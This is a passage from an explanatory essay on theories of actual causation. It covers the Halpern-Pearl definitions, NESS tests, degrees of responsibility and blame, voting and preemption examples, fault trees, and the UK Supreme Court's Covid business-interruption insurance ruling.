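When we test whether voter 1's vote is a cause, we must leave the other ten votes with Mr. B, who then wins 10–1. The same is true for every voter, so no single vote is a cause. A group of five is not a cause either, since Mr. B would still have six votes. But if any six voters had chosen Mr. G, Mr. B would have lost, so each group of six is a cause. There are 462 such groups, and each vote belongs to 252 of them. Halpern calls each vote in such a group *part of a cause*. Larger groups, including all eleven votes together, are not causes because they fail the minimality condition.

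These groups of six happen to be the minimal sufficient sets in Wright's test, but the two ideas differ. A minimal sufficient set is a smallest group whose votes guarantee the victory, while a cause under the modified definition is a smallest group that could have prevented it by voting differently. For the seven polluters, five discharges are needed to produce the injury but only three abstentions to prevent it, so there are 35 causes of three polluters each. In general, when n parties contribute and the threshold is k, each minimal sufficient set has k members and each cause has n − k + 1.

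Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two. The election illustrates why. In any group of six voters that includes voter 1, if the other five members switched their votes, voter 1 would become pivotal. The converse does not always hold, and the exceptions are much of the case for the modified definition.

### Halpern's reasons for the change

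Halpern began with how people argue about two stones thrown at a bottle, one of which arrives first. They point to the stone that hit the bottle, which suggests that the test should stay close to the actual facts. Several other examples support this restriction.

In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee, which the victim drinks and survives. Under the original and updated definitions, the antidote is a cause of the survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Halpern thinks most people would disagree. The modified definition does not let us add the poison when we test the antidote on its own, so the antidote is not a cause. It is still part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint, because the victim would have died if there had been poison and no antidote. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable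 but accepts that intuitions may vary. The label "part of a cause" therefore applies both to an antidote that had nothing to neutralize and to a vote that was actually cast and counted.

In another example, from Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1, and is on if at least two of them match. Switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are at −1, so A seems to have nothing to do with the light. But if B were at 1, the lamp would be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0. This makes A's position a cause under the original and updated definitions, but not under the modified one.

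The most important test for partial causes involves two companies that pollute a river and kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60. If the fish die only at 120 kilograms or more, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 kilograms are enough, each company is a cause under the earlier definitions, but under the modified definition only the two together are a cause. If 80 kilograms are enough, A is sufficient alone, and B is neither necessary nor sufficient. The modified definition then makes A the only cause, and B is not part of any cause. Under the earlier definitions, B is a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing.

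Halpern does not claim to know the right answer in that last case. He notes that the law would typically count B as a contributing cause, and he questions whether this should depend on how much A could dump. Wright's test counts B, because a sufficient set can include B's 60 kilograms and only 30 of A's. So the two approaches differ on whether the smaller polluter contributed at all, not just on what to call its contribution.

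The modified definition is also easier to compute. The original requires us to search for a suitable contingency and, for each candidate, check every subset of the remaining variables. Under the modified definition, we need one search for a set of facts to hold fixed and a separate check that the cause is minimal.

Halpern concedes that the earlier definitions arguably have an advantage when a lightning strike and a dropped match would each have been enough to start a forest fire, because they count both as causes. The modified definition counts each as only part of a cause. But it distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match, where it counts each as a cause in its own right. The earlier definitions give the same answer for both fires.

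The answer can also change when we add variables. Halpern adds three variables to the forest fire, for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone, and from both together. If we freeze the first two at their actual value of 0 and take away the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a full cause. We can do the same with the election by adding a variable for each winning total, from six votes to eleven. If we freeze the variable for "exactly ten votes" at 0 and switch voter 1, the variable for eleven votes becomes 0 while the one for ten stays at 0, so Mr. B loses and voter 1's vote is a cause. Adding a single variable for the total does not have this effect.

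Halpern defends such results by arguing that anyone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares how the outcome came about. That is reasonable for a fire, which may burn differently when it has two sources. It is less convincing for the election, because the extra variables describe only the count, and the test requires us to imagine a count that ignores ten valid votes.

### Livengood's voters

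In *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios*, Livengood (2013) uses elections to challenge theories of this kind. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) recounts the cases and replies to them.

Suppose that candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Under the updated definition, the two people who voted for B are causes of A's victory. If eight of A's supporters switched to C, A would still win by nine votes to eight, but if one of B's supporters also switched to C, A and C would tie. B's supporters would not be causes if C were not an option, and it is odd that a candidate with no votes should make this difference.

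The modified definition avoids this result because we may not move A's supporters to C as a background change. The causes are groups made up only of A's supporters. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* gives the size of these groups as ten, but eight is enough, since B would have won 10–9 if eight people had switched from A to B.

In Livengood's other case, Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district and do not vote. Jill would normally have voted Democrat but was disgusted by the process. Jack would normally have voted Republican but correctly assumed that his vote would not matter. In a simple model, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because if enough other votes had been switched, one more Democratic vote would have denied the Republicans their win. It seems wrong to treat Jack and Jill alike.

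The modified definition does not fully solve this problem. Suppose that the Republicans win 80–19. If thirty Republican voters had switched, the party would still have won 50–49, but if Jack had also voted Democrat, the result would have been a tie. Those thirty votes and Jack's abstention form a minimal group, so his abstention is part of a cause, and so is Jill's.

Halpern offers two ways to separate Jill's abstention from Jack's. The first is to treat firm preferences as exogenous, which means taking them as given and varying only whether each person votes. Jill's abstention is then a cause and Jack's is not. Halpern calls this "somewhat draconian" and prefers to rank situations by how normal they are. It would be normal for Jill to vote Democrat and very abnormal for Jack, so Jill's abstention is a much better candidate for a cause. He uses the same ideas to explain why people say that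 Ralph Nader caused Al Gore to lose the 2000 US presidential election but not that Gore caused Nader to lose. If most Bush and Gore supporters would never have changed their minds, no realistic change would have let Nader win.

These replies suit close contests, where analysts explain the result by pointing to swing voters. They work less well for the 11–0 election. If at least six of Mr. B's supporters were so loyal that we treat their votes as fixed, he wins whatever the others do. The remaining votes are then not causes or even parts of causes, and the loyal votes cannot be causes because we have made them part of the background. The victory would therefore have no causes among the votes. The softer approach, which only ranks causes, avoids this conclusion.

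### One sixth of the responsibility

Under the original definition, each vote for Mr. B is a cause whether he wins 11–0 or 6–5. Chockler and Halpern wanted a measure that distinguishes the two elections. They set the *degree of responsibility* of an event at 0 if it is not a cause, and otherwise at

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other variables that we must change from their actual values to make the event pivotal in the way AC2 requires.

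In the 11–0 election, N is 5, because if we switched only four other votes, Mr. B would still win with six votes without voter 1. Each vote therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is pivotal, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. Votes for the loser have a degree of 0.

The formula for any threshold case follows from the same reasoning. A contribution is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the others remain. There are n − 1 others, so we must remove (n − 1) − (k − 1) = n − k of them. The degree of responsibility is therefore

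1 / (n − k + 1).

The denominator is also the number of members in each cause under the modified definition.

| Case | n | k | Minimal sufficient sets | Causes under the modified definition | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two merging campfires | 2 | 1 | 2 single fires | 1 pair | 1/2 |
| Three people leaning on a car | 3 | 2 | 3 pairs | 3 pairs | 1/2 |
| Seven polluters | 7 | 5 | 21 groups of five | 35 groups of three | 1/3 |
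| Election won 11–0 | 11 | 6 | 462 groups of six | 462 groups of six | 1/6 |
| Election won 6–5 | 6 | 6 | 1 group of six | 6 single votes | 1 |
| Twenty-six mill owners, if twenty were enough | 26 | 20 | 230,230 groups of twenty | 657,800 groups of seven | 1/7 |

The degree depends only on the surplus, n − k. If a candidate wins 506–495, the surplus is five votes, so each of the 506 supporters has a degree of 1/6, the same as in the 11–0 election. The degree measures how close a contribution came to being pivotal, not how much of the total it supplied. Unlike rival measures, this one doesn't divide a fixed total of responsibility into shares, so the degrees add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election.

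The same limitation appears in the case of Harriet, who supplied 1 percent of the force needed to move the car while seven others supplied 33 percent each. If four of the stronger people had stood back, the other three would have supplied 99 percent, and Harriet would have been pivotal. To make one of the stronger people pivotal, we also have to remove four of the others, so that only Harriet and two strong people are pushing alongside that person. Fewer changes are not enough in either case, so all eight people have a degree of responsibility of 1/5. Anyone who thinks Harriet bears less responsibility than the others needs a different measure.

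Chockler and Halpern do not present their degree of responsibility as a measure of moral responsibility, which would have to account for people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. One use is in engineering, where a low degree is a sign of a robust design. If a system needs only one of its three working components, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive the loss of any two.

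They also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before acting. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A voter who thought that 11–0 and 6–5 were equally likely would have a degree of blame of 7/12 for electing Mr. B, the average of 1/6 and 1. Halpern suggests using blame for the smaller of the two companies that polluted the river, because it might not have known how much the other would dump.

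### One vote or the whole group?

The original and updated definitions count each vote as a cause, while the modified one counts only groups of votes. Philosophers have a similar dispute about overdetermination. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) considers two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same instant, when either rock alone would have shattered it. *Individualists* say that each throw was a cause, while *collectivists* say that only the two throws together were. Schaffer gives four arguments for individualism, all designed for contributors that were sufficient alone. No single vote was sufficient, so some of these arguments may not apply to votes.

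His first argument is that each throw supports the predictions, explanations and judgments of responsibility we expect a cause to support. If we know that someone threw a rock hard and accurately at a window, we can predict that the window will break, and afterward the throw explains why it broke. A judge would also hold each vandal responsible. Much of this does not carry over to the election. Knowing that one person voted for Mr. B is a poor basis for predicting his victory, and that one vote does not explain it. Responsibility carries over better, since someone who votes for a harmful policy can hardly escape all criticism just because it passed easily.

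Schaffer next argues that a complete process connects each throw to the broken window. Nothing interrupts either rock, whereas an unused backup never completes its process. The same is true of the votes, since every ballot follows the same path into the box and into the count. It is also true of the polluters' discharges, which all reach the plaintiff.

The third argument is a dilemma for collectivists. If neither rock individually caused anything, it is mysterious how the two together could break a window. But if each caused part of the shattering, it is hard to deny that each was a cause of it, especially since each part was enough to break the window. A single vote, however, is not enough to elect Mr. B. The power of a group of votes is not mysterious either, since it comes from adding them up and comparing the total with six. But Schaffer also mentions the straw that breaks the camel's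 back, which contributes only one straw's weight and is still a cause. A vote likewise adds one to the total that made Mr. B the winner.

Finally, Schaffer observes that people's judgments depend on how the case is described. They tend to think of nine riflemen as nine causes and of one firing squad as one cause. An individualist can explain this by conversational relevance. When the topic is the squad, people set its members aside, much as they ignore the gunpowder. Schaffer thinks collectivists have no comparable explanation for individualist judgments. The same argument applies to "eleven voters" and "the electorate".

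In defense of collectivism, the philosopher D. H. Mellor argued that a cause must make its effect more likely, and that neither rock does so when the other is already certain to break the window. Schaffer answers that some undoubted causes make their effects less likely, as when a weak thrower breaks a window but keeps a stronger one from trying. Martin Bunzl denied that overdetermination is possible, since each rock affects exactly how the window shatters. In the same way, each vote was necessary for Mr. B to win *by eleven to none*, but the question was why he won. Schaffer adds that if we describe outcomes so finely, even a hound baying in the distance becomes a cause of a murder, because its sound slightly changes how the murder happens.

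The second and third arguments are good reasons to say that each vote contributed. They are weaker reasons to call a vote a cause rather than part of one, but that distinction matters little in threshold cases, because all three definitions give the same contributors. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the modified definition. The distinction matters more in law. Schaffer cites Tony Honoré's point that a court has to establish each person's responsibility independently unless they acted in concert. A finding that a group of polluters caused an injury does not settle the case against any one of them, unless being part of a cause is enough for liability.

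Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that there is sometimes no fact of the matter about whether one event caused another, and that this opens new ways of thinking about overdetermination. Berker, in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, holds that votes *ground* a victory rather than cause it, meaning that the candidate wins in virtue of having the votes. Even if Berker is right about elections, the puzzle remains for the car and the polluted river, where the contributions plainly cause something.

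### Fault trees and fish

Engineers face similar questions when a system with redundant parts breaks down. They often use *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a system's failure to the failures of its components. An AND-gate passes on a failure only if all its inputs fail, and an OR-gate does so if any of its own inputs fails. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, July 2026) works out what the three definitions imply for such diagrams.

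Their example is the "fish doorbell" in the Dutch city of Utrecht, which helps migrating fish pass through a lock. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see fish, and the lock's operator can also watch the camera. The lock stays closed if the electricity fails or if neither the public nor the operator acts.

Engineers look for *minimal cut sets*, groups of component failures that are just enough to make the whole system fail. Here one such set contains only the electricity, and the other contains the public and the operator. A minimal cut set is the same thing as a minimal sufficient set. Engineers normally use these sets to identify possible failures, but they also help explain failures that have already happened.

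Caltais and colleagues prove that if every failure in a minimal cut set has occurred, each of them is a cause under the original and updated definitions. So in such systems, anything that passes Wright's test also passes both definitions. The reverse holds for some tree shapes, including those where a single OR-gate combines several AND-gates. The 11–0 election has this form, with 462 AND-gates, one for each group of six votes, so Wright's test and both definitions must give the same results for it.

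Under the modified definition, a group of failures is a cause if the system would have worked without them, with every other failure still in place, and removing only some of them would not have been enough. Suppose that the electricity, the public and the operator all fail. The causes are then the electricity and the public as one pair, and the electricity and the operator as another. The public and the operator together are not a cause, because the lock would still have had no power. A worked example in the paper lists that pair as a cause, which does not fit the paper's own theorem. If the failures that occurred form exactly one minimal cut set, each failure is a cause by itself, because preventing any one of them would have kept the system working, just as changing any one winning vote would change the result of a 6–5 election.

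The definitions also differ in how much they depend on the layout of the tree. Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator does not. In the tree above, the public's failure is not a cause of the lock's failure under the original definition, because the alert still worked. But we can express the same logic with two OR-gates feeding an AND-gate. The lock then fails if either the electricity or the public fails and either the electricity or the operator fails. In this version, an unbroken chain of failures leads from the public to the lock, so the public's failure is a cause under the original definition.

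The updated definition gives the same answer for these two trees but not for every such pair. Under the modified definition, only the logic determines which basic components are causes. Caltais and colleagues regard sensitivity to layout as an advantage, because the gates in between stand for real events or subsystems, which could fail or be repaired independently of their inputs.

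## A stone that arrives too late: contributors and unused backups

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone accurately at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Philosophers treat this as the standard case of preemption. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because without it Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. Yet hardly anyone doubts that her throw, not his, caused the bottle to break.

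Each of those stones was sufficient alone. For a case where no stone is necessary or sufficient, we can replace the bottle with a thick pane of glass. One stone only cracks the pane, but two will break it, whether they strike together or one after the other. Three stones strike at the same moment and break the pane. A fourth, equally well aimed, arrives a moment later and flies through the empty frame.

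The first three stones are like the three people leaning on the car. Any two of them would have broken the pane, but one alone would only have cracked it, so no single stone was necessary or sufficient. The same is true of the fourth stone. It was a real backup, since it would have broken the pane if only one of the others had struck, but it never touched the glass. An account of partial causes should count the first three throws and leave out the fourth, and asking whether each was necessary or sufficient does not distinguish them.

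### A sufficient set with the wrong member

Under Wright's NESS test, a condition was a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Throws 1 and 4 are sufficient together, whatever the other two people do. If either of them throws, that stone and stone 1 break the pane, and otherwise stone 4 hits the already cracked pane and breaks it. Throw 4 is necessary to the set because throw 1 alone doesn't guarantee that the pane will break. On this simple reading of the test, the late throw was a cause.

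In a similar case that Wright discussed in 1985, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright argued that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela "drank the tea and was alive when the poison took effect". Similarly, throw 4 could be a cause only if the pane was still unbroken when stone 4 arrived. The pane was already broken, so throw 4 did not contribute to the breaking.

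Halpern agrees with the verdict but denies that the test supports it. If Claire poisons the tea and Pamela drinks it, Pamela ends up dead whether she is alive when the poison takes effect or already dead, so the two conditions are just as sufficient for her death without Wright's third one. The list of conditions also has no clear end, since some people might be immune to the poison, and someone might have given her an antidote in time. Halpern concludes that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient", and that a good definition will need something like the equations of a causal model.

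The objection also applies to the pane. If "sufficient" means only that the outcome is guaranteed, throws 1 and 4 are sufficient, and Wright needs a reason to require more than a guarantee, besides getting the right answer.

### Recording which stones struck

A causal model does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose the model contains only the four throws and the pane, and its equation is that the pane breaks if at least two people throw. All four throws play the same role in this equation, so no definition that relies on the model alone could count three of them as contributors and exclude the fourth. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, every group of three throws is a cause, and throw 4 is part of three such groups.

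For Suzy and Billy, Halpern and Pearl added variables for whether each stone hit the bottle. We can do the same for the pane. Let T1 to T4 be 1 if the person throws, H1 to H4 be 1 if the stone strikes, and B be 1 if the pane breaks:

H1 = T1, H2 = T2, H3 = T3

H4 = 1 if T4 = 1 and H1 + H2 + H3 ≤ 1, and H4 = 0 otherwise

B = 1 if H1 + H2 + H3 + H4 ≥ 2, and B = 0 otherwise

Everyone throws, so H1, H2 and H3 are 1 and H4 is 0. The modified definition allows us to freeze H4 at 0. If we then take away throws 1 and 2, only stone 3 strikes and the pane survives. Taking away just one of them would not have saved the pane, so the pair is a cause. The same is true of any two of the first three throws, so each of the three is part of a cause, like each push on the car.

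Throw 4 is not part of any cause. It can affect the pane only through H4, which was actually 0. Removing the throw has the same effect on the pane as freezing H4 at 0, so the minimality condition excludes throw 4 from any group. The original and updated definitions also exclude it. They let us make throw 4 pivotal by removing two of the other throws, but clause (b) then requires the pane to break even when H4 is reset to 0, and the pane does not break in that case.

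With Suzy and Billy, the same method makes Suzy's throw a cause by itself. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives without her throw.

These verdicts depend on the added variables, which need a better justification than producing the desired answer. Halpern holds that causation is relative to a model and that there is no single right choice of variables. He considers this a strength, because people can then argue about which model better represents the world. He also observes that many added variables are harmless. In Pamela's case, variables for immunity and the antidote would not change the result, but a variable for whether she was alive when the poison took effect is essential.

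That reply does not explain why a model with only the throws is worse. One reason is that such a model omits a physical difference between the stones, which anyone could check on film without having a view about causes. Another is that a strike can be changed independently of the throw, for example by catching the stone in flight. Freezing H4 at 0 while only one other stone strikes therefore describes a possible situation, unlike freezing a variable for "exactly ten votes" in the 11–0 election.

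Fischer (2021), in *Actual Causation*, accepts the verdict on Suzy and Billy but objects to the usual model of the case. In that model, Suzy's hit directly prevents Billy's. In fact, Billy's stone misses because the bottle is already broken, and a feeble hit from Suzy that left the bottle standing would not have stopped it. Fischer prefers a less familiar model, also from Halpern and Pearl, that tracks the state of the bottle from moment to moment. For the pane, let G1 be the state of the glass after the first three stones and G2 its state after the fourth, with 0 for whole, 1 for cracked and 2 for broken:

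G1 = min(T1 + T2 + T3, 2)

H4 = 1 if T4 = 1 and G1 < 2, and H4 = 0 otherwise

G2 = min(G1 + H4, 2)

If we freeze H4 at 0 and take away throws 1 and 2, the glass is cracked at the first moment and stays cracked. The verdicts are the same as before, and the model now represents why the fourth stone struck nothing. But it treats the glass being broken at one moment and at the next as separate facts. Lewis worried that there was no principled rule for when to divide events so finely, but Fischer argues that the division is justified here because it shows how the backup failed.

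The degree of responsibility also depends on what we may freeze. Halpern gives Suzy a degree of 1 if we may imagine Billy's accurate throw missing an intact bottle, and 1/2 if we must imagine that he did not throw. Each of the first three stones has a degree of 1/2 under the first rule and 1/3 under the second, stricter rule. To make throw 1 pivotal, we must remove throw 2 or throw 3, and under the stricter rule we must also remove throw 4. Throw 4 has a degree of 0 under both rules.

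### Equations in place of causal laws

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, provides the definition of sufficiency that Halpern found missing. Wright had explained sufficiency through causal laws. Beckers uses equations instead, because they also state what determines an outcome and run in one direction. A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if the equation for that outcome produces it whatever the values of the variables outside the set. An event *directly NESS-causes* the outcome if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be if the event were removed from the set.

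Strikes 1 and 2 together meet this standard, because the pane breaks whatever the other stones do. Strike 1 is necessary to that set, so it directly NESS-causes the breakage. Throws 1 and 4 do not meet the standard, because the equation for the pane includes strikes but not throws. If someone caught all the stones, the pane would survive however many people had thrown.

An event NESS-causes an outcome if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from the event to the outcome. Throw 1 directly NESS-causes strike 1, which directly NESS-causes the breakage, so throw 1 NESS-causes the breakage. No such chain leads from throw 4 to the breakage, because it would have to pass through H4, and throwing a stone is never a necessary part of what makes the stone fail to strike.

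This also limits the list of conditions that worried Halpern, because a sufficient set needs only what the equation mentions, though someone still has to decide what the equation includes. In correspondence with Beckers, Wright remained opposed to counterfactual analyses and skeptical of formal accounts built on structural equations. Beckers replies that using the equations does not commit anyone to a counterfactual theory, and gives as an example the chained definition, which does not depend on what would have happened without the event.

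But chaining NESS-causes can give odd results. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy's stone breaks the bottle. Her stone did not hit because she did not throw it. The fact that it did not hit, together with Billy's throw, was sufficient for his stone to hit, and his hit broke the bottle. Suzy's not throwing therefore NESS-causes the breakage, which Beckers considers unacceptable.

Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a remedy that required the event to NESS-cause the outcome in the actual scenario, and at least one alternative to the event *not* to NESS-cause it if that alternative happened instead. This rules out Suzy's restraint, since her throwing would also have NESS-caused the breakage. But it also rules out her throw in the original story, because her restraint would have led to the breakage through Billy.

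The *counterfactual NESS definition* fixes this by comparing routes. An event is a cause if it NESS-causes the outcome along some route and at least one alternative to it would not have NESS-caused the outcome along that route or any part of it. Suzy's throw is a cause because it works through her own hit, whereas her restraint would have worked through Billy's hit, which is not on that route. Her restraint is not a cause, because its route runs through the variable for her hit and then the one for Billy's, and her throw would have broken the bottle using only part of that route.

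Both the definition with Vennekens and the counterfactual NESS definition count only the first three throws as causes of the pane's breaking. Had person 1 not thrown, stones 2 and 3 would still have struck together and the fourth would still have come too late, so person 1's holding back would not have led to the breakage by any route. The earlier definition succeeds here only because more stones struck together than were needed. If two stones had struck together and a third had come late, holding back one of the two would have let the late stone help break the pane, and the definition would have failed as it does for Suzy.

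### Twelve ways to be a necessary element

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) sets out the options more systematically. A set is *directly* sufficient if the outcome follows whatever values the other variables take, and *strongly* sufficient if a chain of directly sufficient sets leads to the outcome. It is *weakly* sufficient if the outcome follows when we fix the members of the set and let the other variables follow their equations. We can require any of these in every context or only in the actual one, which makes six kinds of sufficiency.

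"Necessary" also has two readings. On the *contrastive* reading, the set must stop being sufficient when we replace the event with some alternative. On the *minimal* reading, it must stop being sufficient when we delete the event. Combining the options gives twelve definitions, though some are equivalent and one is impossible to satisfy.

One of the twelve definitions is the simple test under which the late stone counted. Throws 1 and 4 are weakly sufficient in every context, but not if person 4 does not throw. Billy's throw passes in the same way, since the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws. Beckers rejects the definition for this reason.

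If we require weak sufficiency only in the actual context and keep the contrastive reading, we get the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The sufficiency condition then holds automatically, as clause (b) would, so what counts as a cause depends only on the contrast. Beckers concludes that this definition is a version of the NESS idea, but that the original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions are not, because their contingencies can include events that never happened.

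Beckers prefers to combine strong sufficiency with the contrastive reading. Throws 1 and 2 together are strongly sufficient, because they guarantee two strikes and two strikes guarantee the breakage, but throw 2 without throw 1 is not. Each of the first three throws is therefore a cause in its own right, not just part of one, and throw 4 is not a cause.

A vote on a ranch shows that this difference can matter. Five people decide whether to go on a round-up. If voters 1 and 2 agree, their choice wins. If voters 2 to 5 all agree and voter 1 disagrees, voter 1 wins. Otherwise, the majority decides. Voters 1 and 2 vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so everyone goes. Under the modified definition, even the votes to stay are parts of causes. For example, if voters 2 and 3 both switched sides, the majority would decide and everyone would stay home, but neither switch alone would change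 the outcome. Under Beckers's definition, only the votes of voters 1 and 2 count. Halpern agrees with this answer but would reach it by adding variables.

### Forgetting the outcome

To test whether an event is a cause, Andreas and Günther keep a model's equations but remove information about what occurred until the model no longer determines whether the outcome did. They then put the suspected cause back. It passes the test if the outcome now follows, and still follows when we impose any of the other actual facts. The test does not require imagining that the event did not happen.

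If we remember only that person 2 threw, the pane may or may not have broken. Once we add throw 1, it must have broken, and this remains true whatever actual facts we add about the other stones. For throw 4, we can remember only throw 1 and add throw 4, and the breakage follows. This is the misleading set from the simple NESS test. But if we also add the actual fact that stone 4 struck nothing, the breakage no longer follows. Remembering more doesn't make throw 4 a cause, because any facts that guarantee two strikes among the first three stones already guarantee the breakage without it. So the first three throws are causes and the fourth is not.

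They argue that accounts based on contingencies face a general problem, which they illustrate with a railway switch. A person flips the switch, and an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin farther on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. Flipping the switch does not seem to have caused the arrival. Let F stand for the flip, R and L for the train's taking the right or left track, and E for its arrival:

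R = F, L = 1 − F, E = max(R, L)

The modified definition allows us to freeze L at 0. If we then remove the flip, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. Freezing Billy's miss made Suzy's throw a cause in the same way. Andreas and Günther conclude that contingencies are needed to handle preemption but give the wrong answer for switches. Their own test avoids this problem. The equations guarantee that the train arrives however much we forget, so the outcome is never left open and nothing in the model can restore it.

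The charge depends on giving each track its own variable. As Beckers recounts, Halpern and Pearl used one variable for which track the train takes, which leaves no separate fact about the left track to hold fixed. Beckers adds a third value to this variable, for a train that breaks down and takes neither track, and finds that the flip is still not a cause under the updated definition or his own. But anyone who defends separate variables for the strikes because someone could catch a stone needs another reason to refuse them for the tracks, since someone could also block the left track.

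Andreas and Günther's test also runs into trouble when the model becomes more realistic. If the train can arrive on a track only when that track is clear, we can forget whether the track was clear. The flip then restores the arrival, so the test counts it as a cause. Andreas and Günther therefore add the condition that an event is not a cause if its absence would also produce the outcome in such a model. With the left track clear, the train would also have arrived if the switch had not been flipped, so the flip is excluded again.

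This condition can exclude too much. In a common example of preemption, a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. The trainee's shot is clearly a cause of the death. Suppose the model has a variable for whether the trainee's gun was loaded. If we ignore the fact that it was loaded, the outcome is open, and removing the trainee's attempt makes the supervisor shoot and the victim die. Under the added condition, the trainee then does not count as a cause of the death. The pane example avoids this problem because strikes, not throws, keep the fourth stone out. Any facts that guarantee the breakage without throw 1 also guarantee it with throw 1.

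### Three relations instead of one

Fischer suggests that such disputes persist because people expect one relation to fit every case. An event is a *total* cause if it passes the but-for test. It is a *path-changing* cause if the outcome depends on it when we hold certain other facts at their actual values. A single event is a *contributing* cause if it meets the updated Halpern-Pearl definition, which also allows imagined changes. Every total cause is path-changing, and every path-changing cause is contributing.

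Suzy's throw is a path-changing cause. So is flipping the switch, if each track has its own variable. The flip affected how the train arrived but not whether it did, which may explain why opinions about switches differ. The first three stones are only contributing causes, and the fourth is not a cause of any kind. Holding actual facts fixed never makes any one of the first three necessary, because the other two also struck.

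The table gives the verdicts on the pane when the model includes the strikes.

| Account | Each of the first three throws | The fourth throw |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| NESS with weak sufficiency in every context | Cause | Cause |
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | Part of a cause, in pairs | Not part of a cause |
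| NESS with chains | Cause | Not a cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | Cause | Not a cause |
| Strong sufficiency with contrastive necessity | Cause | Not a cause |
| Removing information about the outcome | Cause | Not a cause |
| Total, path-changing and contributing causes | Contributing cause only | None of the three |

Fischer defends the distinctions as useful to someone who wants to prevent an outcome. Stopping a total cause is enough to prevent it. Someone who stops a path-changing cause must also deal with the consequences of stopping it, as when someone stops Suzy and then has to catch Billy's stone. Saving the pane from the four stones takes more, because someone must stop two of the first three and catch the fourth.

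The distinctions also help when one contributor controls another. In an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader and an obedient henchman shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The henchman shoots only because the leader does, so the death depends on the leader's shot. Under the modified definition, the leader's shot is therefore a cause by itself, and the henchman's shot is not part of any cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. Fischer counts the leader's shot as a total cause and the henchman's as a contributing one, which distinguishes the two shots while still treating both as causes.

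Since contributing causes include all the others, a critic could say that contributing is the one real relation and the other two are special cases. Fischer accepts the nesting but argues that the broad category alone is too coarse to explain why the leader and the henchman seem different. The broad category also has the faults of the updated definition. For example, it would count the two votes for B in Livengood's three-candidate election as contributing causes of A's victory.

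## Covid cases and a lockdown: the UK insurance ruling

In March 2020, the UK government closed pubs, restaurants, shops and many other businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19. Many owners had insurance against losses that followed a case of infectious disease near their premises, often within 25 miles, but their insurers declined to pay. The government had acted on information about cases across the country, and it would probably have ordered the same closures if nobody within 25 miles of a particular pub had been ill. The cases in one district would not have been enough for a national lockdown either, so their role was like that of Able's push on the car.

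The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, brought a test case against eight insurers on behalf of policyholders. In the resulting judgment, *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that the local Covid cases were still causes of the closures.

We can describe the facts as a rough threshold case. Suppose n cases had occurred in the country, m of them within 25 miles of the pub, and k cases would have been enough to make the government act. Even as a group, the local cases were unnecessary if n − m was at least k, and insufficient if m was less than k. The government had no fixed number in mind, but both conditions probably held for almost any pub. The FCA showed the court a map on which 20 circles, each with a 25-mile radius, roughly cover England. If we remove the cases in any one circle, those in the other 19 remain,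 so under the but-for test no circle's cases would count as a cause.

Causation became the central issue because of how the court read the policies. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, treated each person's illness as a separate event and held that the policies covered only the effects of illnesses inside the radius. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, two of the five judges preferred the lower court's reading, on which a single local case was enough to bring the effects of the whole epidemic under the policy. That reading would leave little dispute about causation, since everyone agreed that the epidemic caused the lockdown. On the majority's reading, policyholders had to show that the local cases caused it.

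### Causes that work together

English insurers normally pay for a loss only if an insured event was its *proximate* cause. Judges ask whether the event made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of things, not whether it was the nearest cause in time. In the First World War, a German submarine torpedoed a ship, which reached a harbor and sank there three days later in wind and waves. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the torpedo was the proximate cause.

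A loss can have two proximate causes. A yacht called the *Miss Jay Jay* sank because of rough seas and a badly designed hull. The policy covered rough seas and neither covered nor excluded bad design, so the insurer had to pay. If a policy expressly excludes one of the causes, the insurer generally does not have to pay.

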